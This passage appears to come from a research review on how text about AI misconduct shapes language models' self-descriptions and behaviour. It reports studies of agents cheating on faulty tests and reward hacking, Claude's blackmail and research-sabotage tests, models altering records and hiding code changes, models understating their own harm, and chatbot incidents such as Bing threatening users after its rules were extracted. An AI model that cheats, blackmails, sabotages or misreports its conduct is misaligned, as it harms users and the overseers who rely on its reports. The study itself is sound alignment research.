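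GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between the two presentations. Grok 4.1 continued harmful answers fairly often when they appeared as its own earlier replies (35% of the time for finance), but less than 2% of the time when they appeared as tool output, which is how search results often arrive. In Gemini's finance test, the gap was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer contexts, as the model refused more often.

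Labeling material as untrusted can protect a susceptible model. Liu's team wrote messages that urged Gemini to copy the harmful pattern, which worked 40% to 56% of the time. After they added a system message marking the material as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned replies in four tests of 105 replies each. The system message changed both the label and the priority of the instructions, so it isn't clear how much the label alone contributed.

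### Reports about what another agent did

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tests a situation closer to that of a model reading about AI misconduct. The researchers gave 1,260 AI agents, built on seven models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, coding tasks with one faulty test. In one task, the instructions asked for the standard leap-year rule, but the test wrongly expected 1900 to be a leap year. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing in the wrong answer for 1900.

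The agents worked in teams of three and shared a chat with a fourth member, which the researchers controlled. In some teams this member posted that it had cheated, adding "Everyone does it with these broken suites". In others it posted that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, and in the rest it stayed silent. The agents cheated 66.2% of the time after the confession, 62.9% with the silent teammate and 55.7% after the honest message. Compared with silence, the confession led to about 14 more cheats among 420 agents, and the honest message prevented about 30. The messages affected only models that did not already respond consistently to such tasks.

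The confession had a clearer effect on what agents wrote when they cheated than on whether they cheated. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% claimed in their own words that cheating was normal if they had read the confession, compared with 3.4% if the teammate had been silent. A web page that describes misconduct as typical of AI might therefore change how a model describes itself more than how it behaves, though a message from a teammate facing the same problem is a much stronger prompt than a news article.

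Whether the wrongdoer in the story is punished also matters. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured how often models obeyed a rule after learning that a peer had paid a fine, escaped one or complied. The table gives the results for a small fine, with 25 runs planned for each figure.

| Model | No report | Peer fined | Peer escaped | Peer complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
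| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 84% | 100% | 52% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 79% | 64% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38% | 100% | 28% | 62% |

Each run accounts for four percentage points, so the smaller differences could be chance. With larger fines, most models complied nearly every time, whatever they had read. But for Qwen and Kimi, the effect of reading about a violation depended heavily on whether it was punished, and for Kimi a punished violation encouraged compliance more than an example of compliance did. Counting negative pages would therefore not capture the effect of how each story ends. An article that describes an AI system's misconduct and the developer's response is closer to the "fined" case, while a post boasting that a chatbot got away with something is closer to the "escaped" one.

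Statements about the current task can have a larger effect than stories about others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents working alone cheated on a similar coding problem. When the instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The researchers found that this sentence explained why agents in teams had cheated more, which had at first seemed to be an effect of being in a team. A test of what a model does after reading about AI misconduct would need to control for any accompanying hint about what the user wants, because such a hint could produce the whole effect.

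### Text about the model itself

Retrieved text can change a model's self-description only if the model connects the text with itself. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined the internal activity of several models as they read descriptions of people. When the assistant described itself in the conversation, the models represented its traits almost the same way they represented a third party's. The models therefore showed no sign of a separate store of facts about the self that could protect it from claims in the context. The experiment used traits stated in a conversation, not retrieved reports, so it doesn't show that a model would accept a false report about itself.

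*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) shows how much a model's self-description can depend on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked a model whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 runs, describing itself as an AI language model. When they asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 runs, with walks by a river and waking to birdsong. They argue that the word "I" does not refer to the model, and that the context determines what it stands for. A diary invites fiction, which may explain part of the contrast. If the researchers are right, a page about a model could change how it describes itself for the length of a conversation without changing any stable belief.

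Training can have deeper effects. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models to identify with different things, such as their weights or a single running copy, using texts that mentioned no preferences or actions. After this training, the rate at which models that identified with their weights rejected an operation that would end those weights rose by 45 percentage points. The increase was 52 points for models that identified with a single copy. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI in pretraining can also affect behaviour. These results don't show that a few pages in the context would do the same, because reading, unlike training, doesn't change the weights.

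Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, described earlier, is the closest available test of belief. Records of a model's own behaviour made its predictions about itself somewhat more accurate, so text about a model can influence what it expects of itself. But Blandfort and Pawar did not test press reports or a deliberately skewed selection. They also trained models on records of their own behaviour. The training improved predictions only narrowly, and it changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict, so the records no longer described them accurately.

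## Experiments on what models believe about AI before they search

Before a model reads a web page about itself, it has already learned expectations about how AI systems behave from pretraining on older parts of the same public discussion. If a researcher showed a model five negative pages and it then described itself negatively, the researcher would therefore need to know how it would have described itself without them.

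To study what models believe about AI before they search, some researchers change what a model reads in training. Others ask finished models to predict their own behaviour, then compare the predictions with measurements. Training on ordinary writing about AI makes small models choose harmful actions more often, but finished models mostly describe themselves too favourably.

### Removing and adding text about AI

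In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI and hostile portrayals of other thinking machines, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text.

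Other models were trained on the ordinary text plus documents that language models had written for the experiment. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and each described an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI chose the harmful action in the negative set and the good one in the positive set.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make that successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which tested whether any effect would spread to new situations. At this stage the models had learned only to continue text, so their answers show what they predicted an AI would do.

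| Text about AI in training | Harmful choices, matching questions | Harmful choices, held-out questions | Matching, after further training | Held-out, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Negative documents at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
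| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Positive documents at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

The filtered model made fewer harmful choices on both sets of questions, so something in the web's writing about AI made those choices more likely. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from hostile text, let alone from sharing bias. The ordinary model's 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would produce, so the model had no firm expectation that an AI would behave badly.

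Negative documents spread throughout training raised the rate by only six percentage points, and did not raise it on the held-out questions. About a tenth as many documents, added in a short final stage, raised the held-out rate from 40% to 68%. Tice and colleagues cannot fully explain this. The model trained on negative documents throughout unexpectedly improved early in the second phase of training, while its data still included them. The effect of negative documents about AI evidently depends on when they appear in training, so their number alone is not enough to predict it.

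### After further training

Developers don't release models in this raw state. The team gave every model the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using about two million example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the ordinary and filtered models on the matching questions shrank from 14 points to 4. The model trained on negative documents throughout ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. But when the negative documents came at the end, much of their effect remained after post-training.

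One result suggests that the ordinary model's expectations were partly about AI in particular. On the held-out questions, adding the system prompt "You are an AI assistant" raised its rate of harmful choices from 29% to 39%. The rate barely changed for the filtered model (25% to 26%), which had been trained on little text about AI. This difference is what one would expect if the word "AI" made a model draw on its training text about AIs. But the pattern isn't consistent, since the same prompt made no difference to the model with negative documents throughout.

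Post-training slightly weakened the effect of the positive documents. The team attributes this to its safety examples, which covered misuse and toxic language rather than the deception and power-seeking that the test measured. OLMo 3, a public model of about the same size, scored 15% on the matching questions without any of these documents, close to the 13% of the best model in the table. A developer with a better training process may therefore get most of the benefit without them.

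The study ran each training condition only once, because each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Choosing between two written answers is also much simpler than acting in a realistic situation. The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can shape what a model expects of AI, but weak evidence about how large the effect is in a current commercial model.

### Where the blackmail came from

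Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* applies the same idea to much larger models and to the blackmail test. In a statement on X, Anthropic said it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes the next part of the statement, where Anthropic admits that its post-training had not reduced the behaviour.

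Anthropic had considered three explanations. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Anthropic now thinks the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training examples were ordinary chats, while the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act alone.

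In a related test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour to the character called Claude without changing what the model expected of AI more broadly.

Anthropic also trained a model on made-up stories about AIs that behave well, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Tice and colleagues rewrote classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a cheerful AI companion, but these stories worked much less well than documents about high-stakes decisions. Their models may have been too small to generalise from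 a gentle story to a question about deception.

Other interventions changed post-training instead. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%, and more such examples lowered it to about 1%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked equally well. These results show how to reduce the behaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether hostile text caused it.

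### Objections to the explanation

Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming "the internet at large" for its own product's behaviour. This is partly fair as an objection about responsibility, since a developer chooses its training data and could filter it. But it doesn't address whether text from the internet caused the behaviour. The technical report also puts much of the fault on Anthropic's own safety training.

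A more serious problem is that the experiments tested a way to reduce blackmail, and stories about good AIs would probably reduce it whatever the cause. The model might have learned the behaviour from stories about human blackmailers and put itself in the role of the employee about to lose a job. The scenario also strongly suggests blackmail, because the affair mentioned in the emails has no other purpose in the plot. Or reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on practice tasks, might have made the model slightly inclined to seek power. Anthropic argues against this last possibility on the grounds that misbehaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning. But that training aimed at harmlessness, so it couldn't show what training for other skills does.

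A direct test would be to train a large model without the hostile text and then give it the blackmail scenario. Nobody has published such a test. Tice and colleagues came closest, but they removed nearly all text about AI and used multiple-choice questions.

The kind of text responsible also matters. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) cites a passage in the technical report saying that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Novelists wrote about murderous computers long before people shared news stories about chatbots. If fiction is the main source, Anthropic's explanation could be right even if sharing bias had little effect.

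The press coverage of the blackmail test can't have been the source either, because Anthropic ran these experiments on models that finished pretraining before it published its study of several companies' models. The coverage could have influenced later models such as Claude Fable 5, whose training data runs to January 2026 and so probably includes many retellings of the test.

Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) takes Anthropic's claim as a reason for people to express a more positive view of the world. The small-model results suggest that a developer can do this far more efficiently. Adding 500 million tokens of positive documents in the final stage, a tiny amount compared with the web, nearly eliminated harmful choices before post-training. But both approaches have had limits so far. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, a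 follow-up on its Alignment Science Blog described models altering records and hiding a code change in simulated workplaces.

*Teaching Claude Why* also reports that models trained on documents about Claude gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that searches for its own name could therefore learn something about Claude from a web page without applying it to itself.

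### How well models predict themselves

Trained models have beliefs about themselves that researchers can check against measured behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-predictions were almost unrelated to their behaviour (a correlation of +0.04), but correlation ignores one kind of error.

Their 12 entries were nine models, three of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each of the nine behavioural tests has several conditions. In the test of caving to pressure, for instance, a condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on another one. The model predicts a rate for each subject, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted rates p and the measured rates m:

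r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Here p̄ and m̄ are the averages over all conditions. Suppose the measured rates are 10%, 20% and 60%, and the model predicts 0%, 10% and 50%. Then r is 1, although every prediction is ten points too low. The correlation measures how well a model predicts where it is more likely to go wrong, but not how well it predicts how often. Models often predicted the same rate for every condition, which scores 0. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would cave 0% of the time in every subject.

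The improvement from showing a model the exact test questions (to +0.24) had little to do with self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general did about as well. The average of the other models' predictions about themselves did better, at +0.35, and the average of their measured behaviour, which requires asking the model nothing, reached +0.53. Each model's answers also fitted its own behaviour (+0.27) only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25).

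The models differed from one another in ways their beliefs could have reflected. On a test in which an airline's AI agent can break company rules, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. But each test had only 7 to 33 conditions, so the result for any single model on a single test is very uncertain.

Larger models did not do detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits. They didn't vary the training text, so this remains a hypothesis, though the small-model experiments make it more plausible.

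In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was given only the names of six other models and asked how each would behave. Its answers about each model fitted that model no better than they fitted the others. Four of the six came out after Sonnet 4, so it can't have read about them in training, and the result doesn't show that a model's reputation carries no useful information.

### The flattering shift

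The word "you" affected how high the predictions were. The table covers the six tests in which a high rate is harmful. It shows how far, in percentage points, the models' predictions were from their measured behaviour when the question gave only a general description of the situation.

| Test | Error when asked about itself | Error when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Caving to pressure | −8 | +5 |
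| Choosing a wrong answer for points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking an airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Using forbidden tools under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

The models underestimated their own harmful behaviour on all six tests. More surprisingly, they also underestimated it on four of the six when asked about AI agents in general. If the web had taught them an exaggerated picture of dangerous AI, their estimates for a generic agent should have been too high, especially for blackmail. Those estimates were far too high only for choosing a wrong answer to gain points.

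The understatement is probably smaller across all models than the table suggests. Blandfort and Pawar could score only models whose behaviour varied between conditions, so they left out models that never misbehaved. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for example, took no harmful action in any of the 24 blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, with 20 runs of each. For them a prediction of 0% would have been correct. (The study couldn't rule out that these models recognised the tests.)

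Because the models start with a favourable view of themselves, it is hard to predict how a negative web page would affect their self-estimates. It might move an estimate that is too low closer to the truth, or it might make the model deny the behaviour more firmly. When the researchers described the measured behaviour more explicitly, as picking a wrong answer for points, the average rate that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted for itself fell from 75% to 0%. A headline about an AI's misconduct is at least as explicit, but it also provides evidence, which the description did not.

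### Reading one's own record

Blandfort and Pawar gave models records of their own measured behaviour, and gave the same records to an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4. The models' predictions about themselves were less accurate (+0.19) than Claude Sonnet 4's (+0.28). Taken alone, this suggests that models are worse than outsiders at interpreting records of the models' behaviour.

In a further experiment, each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. Being the subject of a record made little difference, with an average correlation of +0.24 for a model's own record and +0.25 for another's. Sonnet 4's advantage therefore probably reflects its skill as a reader.

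These results are fairly good news for a model that searches the web, because it appears to learn about as much from accurate figures about itself as from figures about another system. They also mean that the model has no inside knowledge that would help it notice a skewed record. If four out of five pages describe deleted files, nothing in these results suggests that the model could tell from its own experience that deletions are rare.

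### Training and retrieval as routes of influence

Pretraining changes a model's weights, so it affects every conversation, whether or not the model searches. A retrieved page affects only the conversation in which the model reads it, unless the assistant saves a note for later or a developer trains a future model on the page.

Training also involves far more text than a search. The smallest dose in *Alignment Pretraining* was 500 million tokens. If ten retrieved pages came to 10,000 tokens (an invented figure), that dose would be 50,000 times as large. The size of the effects in training therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of a search.

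Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, more directly compared putting false statements in a model's prompt with training the model on them. They first put false statements in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model's answers agreed with a statement, they nearly always mentioned its source. On simple questions, the answers presented the statement as the model's own knowledge only 9% of the time. Other copies of the model were each trained on 10,000 documents that presented one false statement as true. These copies used the statement without naming a source much more often, and were less likely to abandon it when a user objected.

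The researchers also compared the models using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced more strongly as the ordinary model processed false statements from the prompt, but not in a model trained on the same statements.

These statements were in system prompts, not web pages, and many contradicted things the model already knew. A page about a newly released model usually doesn't contradict what the model knows, because it describes events that happened after the training data ended. Even the copies that Sutradhar and Roger had trained to absorb facts from the prompt were more likely to attribute such recent events to the prompt. A model that searches the web may similarly present news about itself as something it has read.

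A claim can still affect what a model does without becoming a lasting belief. In early trials, Sutradhar and Roger found that small models often acted as if the fictional situation in an ordinary test prompt were real. But in the earlier experiments on harmful documents, models rarely copied bad behaviour from text given to them as reference material. A page that gives a model false information about its present situation may be more likely to affect what it does than a page about another AI's misconduct.

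Repetition may matter more in training than the quality of the source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training on synthetic documents was most effective when the documents were consistent with each other and repeated the claim directly. The people and institutions making the claim had little influence. If ordinary training works the same way, a hundred rewrites of one news story could outweigh a single careful correction by the developer. When a model retrieves pages, it at least has a chance to compare sources and dates before answering.

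Pretraining and web search also differ in whether a distorted view of AI can become accurate. If pretraining on stories about bad AIs makes a model behave worse, its dark view of AI becomes a more accurate description of its own conduct, which is why Tice's team calls the effect self-fulfilling. When a finished model reads an exaggerated page and repeats it, its weights don't change, so the description is usually wrong.

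One article can influence a model's answers through both search and training data. If a report on the 2025 blackmail test turns up in a search today, the user can open it and check its date and which model it describes. The report may also be in the training data of models released since then, and a model that repeats it from memory may give the user no source to check.

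## Reported cases of chatbots misled by pages about themselves

Users and journalists have caught several chatbots making strange statements about themselves or each other, apparently because of something on the web. A full account of such a case would show what happened, what people wrote about it, which pages the chatbot read, and how its answer followed from them. Most reports omit the pages, because a screenshot of an answer rarely identifies them.

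### Bing's complaint about its press coverage

Microsoft opened the new chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers in February 2023. About a week later, it had a long conversation with Matt O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press (AP). According to the AP's own story, republished by the Texas television station NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, the chatbot complained about news coverage of its mistakes and denied making them. It later compared O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s.

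That coverage was too recent to be in the chatbot's training data, so the complaint must have come from a web search or the conversation itself, or the chatbot invented it. The AP doesn't mention a search, but it reports that Bing became defensive after "a handful of questions about its past mistakes", so the reporter may have raised the subject. Allyn (2023) adds in *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired*, a radio report for NPR, that the hostility began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug on the chatbot because of its inaccuracies.

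NPR's written version, WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), leaves that question out. There, the chatbot "began complaining about past news coverage", so a reader could easily conclude that it had been searching for coverage of itself.

When the AP later asked the chatbot about its behaviour, it replied that it did not recall the conversation and that comparing anyone to Hitler "sounds like a very extreme and unlikely scenario". It seems to have relied on a general, flattering idea of how it was likely to behave, much as the models in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment underestimated their own harmful behaviour. In this case, reading the negative coverage would have made its description of itself more accurate.

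A second Bing case from the same month gives better evidence that the chatbot searched the web. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got it to reveal a list of its confidential rules and posted a screenshot on Twitter. Five days later he asked it what it knew about him. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that it correctly listed public details of his life and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It almost certainly found those details on the web, probably along with his post about the rules, although Time does not identify the pages.

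Von Hagen had published the rules, so what the chatbot read about the leak may not have misled it. But in its reply, the chatbot treated the leaked rules as its own secrets.

### A joke about Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. A Twitter user, Juan Buis, asked it when Google would shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already done so that same day, "after less than six months since its launch", because too few people had adopted it. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) traced the answer to a joke on the forum Hacker News that Google, which is known for closing its own services, would close Bard within a year.

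A joke about next year doesn't explain why Bard gave a past date and a corporate reason for the shutdown. The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) mentions that somebody had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. Bard could have taken the details from that coverage or made them up, and neither article compares the wording of the fake coverage with Bard's.

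Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, then found Bing's chatbot telling users that Google had shut Bard down. It cited the Windows Central article about Bard's mistake as evidence. That article was accurate, and its title called Bard's claim an "obvious mistake". Bing's chatbot had repeated the false statement the article quoted and left out the correction.

Bing Chat had made the same kind of error a month before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 470* records that it answered a query from TechCrunch reporters by citing a news article about ChatGPT disinformation as evidence that the disinformation was true.

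Sean Endicott, who wrote the article, described what happened next in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake* (2023). After about a day, Bing's chatbot said it could not comment on the subject. Later it answered correctly that Bard was still running, and explained the earlier error. Its sources for this answer included Endicott's article twice, first as a copy on the news site MSN and fifth as the original, so someone counting sources would have counted one journalist's work as two confirmations.

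Bing used the same page to support a false answer and, soon afterwards, a true one. Neither outlet explains why the answer changed. Endicott had added a note to his article saying that Bing's claim was wrong, other sites had covered the mistake, and Microsoft may have intervened.

Only Bard gave a wrong answer about itself. Bing's answer was about a competitor's product, but a chatbot could misread an article about itself in the same way. For example, Claude could pick up a false rumour about itself from an article that quotes the rumour to correct it.

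### Grok's surname

Grok's search for a surname, described in xAI's statement, was one step in a sequence that began on 8 July 2025. That day, an earlier version of Grok, which replies to posts on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. The instructions were to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to keep its replies engaging, so it echoed extremist users.

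People turned the name into a meme. xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July, and users soon began asking it for its surname. TechIssuesToday (2025) collected their posts from 13 July. One user, Riley Goodside, asked Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, for its surname in five separate chats, and it answered "Hitler" every time. Other users got "Smith", "4" or "none".

TechIssuesToday considered whether Grok's training could have caused the answer. That is unlikely, since Grok 4 came out the day after the episode and its training data could hardly have included the episode. This supports xAI's account that Grok ran a search, although xAI did not publish the searches.

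In one screenshot from the same day, Grok's displayed reasoning referred to recent posts on X in which Grok 4 Heavy had answered "Hitler" when asked for its surname. The model was now finding reports of its own answer, so each person who posted the answer made it easier for Grok to find again. The new posts also matched the question better than the original meme did, because they were about Grok's surname, not just something Grok had called itself. If Grok 4 favoured close matches, as most of the older models in Wan's experiments did, this feedback loop would have grown stronger as people shared the result.

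### Grok's opinions

xAI's statement also covered a second problem. When a user asked Grok 4 what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject.

Users had already seen Grok look up Elon Musk's views before answering questions, and Willison (2025) documented an example in *Grok*. He asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict", and requested a one-word answer. Grok's displayed reasoning included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of Musk's posts, which together returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and it answered "Israel".

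Another user reported a run in which Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead. It found no recent posts of its own on X, so it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". The display listed 40 web pages, from sources including Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN, and Grok answered "Palestine". This is the clearest reported example of a model consulting press coverage to determine its own stance. Two runs can't show that the choice of search caused the opposite answers, since Grok's answers also vary at random. Separating the two causes would require asking the question many times with each set of pages, and again with search turned off.

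The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and gave a table of arguments for each side. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

For controversial questions, Grok's system prompt contained instructions to find sources representing all sides and a warning that viewpoints from the media are biased. It contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok did so because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later.

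### The new instructions

According to The Decoder, xAI promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment it added to Grok's system prompt on 13 July. But the change it announced on 15 July was to the prompt's instructions. One new line required Grok's answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

Another change dealt with the surname. Willison found that xAI had instructed Grok to rely on its existing knowledge and avoid searching when asked about its identity, behaviour or preferences, with the warning that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted". xAI later added the words "even when asked".

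The explanation behind these changes comes from xAI itself. The company published the new wording but apparently no comparison of Grok's answers before and after the change. Outside evidence for the explanation is stronger for the opinions than for the surname. Several users could see the search queries in the case of the opinions, while the evidence on the surname consists mainly of the dates and a few screenshots.

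A ban on searching works well for the surname question, because no web page could have supplied a better answer than "none". It also works fairly well for questions about the model's preferences, if the developer wants the model to reason for itself. It works less well for questions about the model's behaviour. Grok 4's weights could hardly include the events of 8 July, so if a user asked about them, a model that obeyed the ban would have to admit ignorance or guess, unless the developer had described them in its instructions.

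### Grok's explanations of its suspension

On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour. When the account came back, users asked Grok why it had been suspended.

Gizmodo (2025) found three contradictory answers from Grok about its suspension from X. In one, Grok said the cause was inappropriate posts. In another, which Gizmodo saw only in screenshots it could not verify, Grok said it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. In the third, Grok denied that anything had happened and called the reports "likely misinformation". BOOM reported two more explanations, a French post attributing the suspension to statistics about homicide rates by race and a Portuguese one suggesting "bugs or mass reports". NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes a post saying that Grok was "back and was never suspended".

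X gave no official reason for suspending Grok. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended" (RTHK, *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row*, 2025).

None of these reports shows what Grok read before it answered. It may have searched X, where users were speculating, or it may have made up a plausible reason each time. In the post that NDTV quotes, Grok also dismissed a screenshot of the suspension as a fake stemming from "a July 2025 glitch". It could have learned of that earlier episode from a search, its instructions or the conversation.

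The July instruction not to search may have contributed, since a model that cannot look up its own suspension can do little but guess. But that instruction was written for Grok 4, and the reports don't show whether the account on X was following it in August.

Grok's guesses then entered the news. RTHK's headline uses the Gaza explanation, although the article includes Musk's denial. If Grok later searched for the reason, it would find news pages mentioning Gaza, some of which would trace back to its own posts. If it treated those pages as independent sources, it would be citing itself.

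### Different errors with different causes

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong and by how good the evidence is that the chatbot read the source in question.

| Case | Error | Evidence that the chatbot read the source |
|---|---|---|
| Bing and the AP | Unknown | None |
| Bard's shutdown | Took a joke as fact | Bard cited the comment |
| Bing on Bard's shutdown | Took a quoted error as the article's own claim | Bing cited the article |
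| Grok's surname | Turned a true episode into an identity | xAI's statement and a screenshot |
| Grok's opinions | Took its owner's views as its own | Displayed search queries |
| Grok's suspension | Unknown | None |

Negativity bias is a plausible cause in only some of these cases. It fits the surname case best, since the story of an AI calling itself "MechaHitler" is negative, surprising and morally charged, and all three qualities may have helped the meme spread. The joke about Bard's shutdown was also negative, but Bard's mistake was failing to recognise it as a joke, and a cheerful joke could have fooled it too. When Grok searched for Musk's views, the fault was in the query, so Grok would have made that mistake even if the web had been perfectly balanced.

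Sharing may still have helped in a more general way. Endicott wrote the article because Buis's screenshot was funny, and without the article Bing could not have cited it. The article was a true report about a false statement, and as it spread, it spread the false statement too.

Each question also contained an assumption. Buis's was that Google would shut Bard down, Goodside's was that Grok had a surname, and Willison's was that Grok supported a side. The chatbots answered from whatever pages they found, when they should have challenged the assumption or admitted that there was nothing to find. Willison called his own question "an obvious gotcha", so these cases are weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions.

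### What case reports leave out

Case reports don't show how often chatbots fail. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that Bing's hostile conversations were "a handful of examples" among about a million tester previews. Mehdi had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, and his figures don't give a failure rate. The handful included only conversations that testers had made public, and each tester could have had many others. For illustration, if ten hostile conversations among a million became public, the apparent rate would be one in 100,000. If testers had published only one hostile conversation in a hundred, the true rate would be one in 1,000.

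Repeating a question helps a little in estimating how often a chatbot gives an answer. If Grok 4 Heavy answered "Hitler" 55% of the time, Goodside would have had about a 5% chance of getting that answer five times in a row (0.55⁵), so the true rate in those conditions was probably higher than 55%. But this assumes that Goodside's chats were a fair sample. People who got "none" had little reason to post a recording. If a thousand users had asked and only 5% had got "Hitler", there would still have been 50 striking screenshots to share.

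The answers also change before anyone can study them. Bing's answer about Bard changed while The Verge was writing its article, and xAI changed Grok's instructions within two days of the surname posts. A researcher who tried the same question a week later would have been testing a different system on different pages. Some users asked Grok how it had arrived at "Hitler", but an explanation that a chatbot writes afterwards also needs checking, as the suspension showed.

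The most serious limit of these cases as evidence is that they became known through the same sharing that may distort what models read. People share answers that are funny or alarming, and reporters look for stories among those. A collection of such cases will contain many absurd errors and few dull ones, so it can't show which kind is more common.

Errors caused by over-representation are especially likely to be missing from the table. Every error in it with a known cause involves a statement that somebody could recognise as absurd or a search that somebody could see. If a model read five accurate articles about deleted files and told a user that it often deletes files, the answer would sound reasonable and every source would check out, so nobody would have a reason to take a screenshot.

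## Weighting sources by reliability and independence

Source weighting means giving retrieved pages more or less influence according to how reliable or independent they are. A search system can do this by ranking some pages higher, labelling them for the model or removing repeats. Weighting works on existing pages, so it doesn't depend on people changing what they share.

### The statistical ideal

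Statisticians correct a skewed sample with inverse-probability weighting, in which each item counts in proportion to one divided by its chance of entering the sample. In the earlier invented example, 100,000 failures and 900,000 other episodes each left 90 highly ranked pages. A failure had a 0.09% chance of producing such a page and any other episode had a 0.01% chance, so the weights are about 1,111 and 10,000:

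90 × 1,111 ≈ 100,000 failures

90 × 10,000 = 900,000 other episodes

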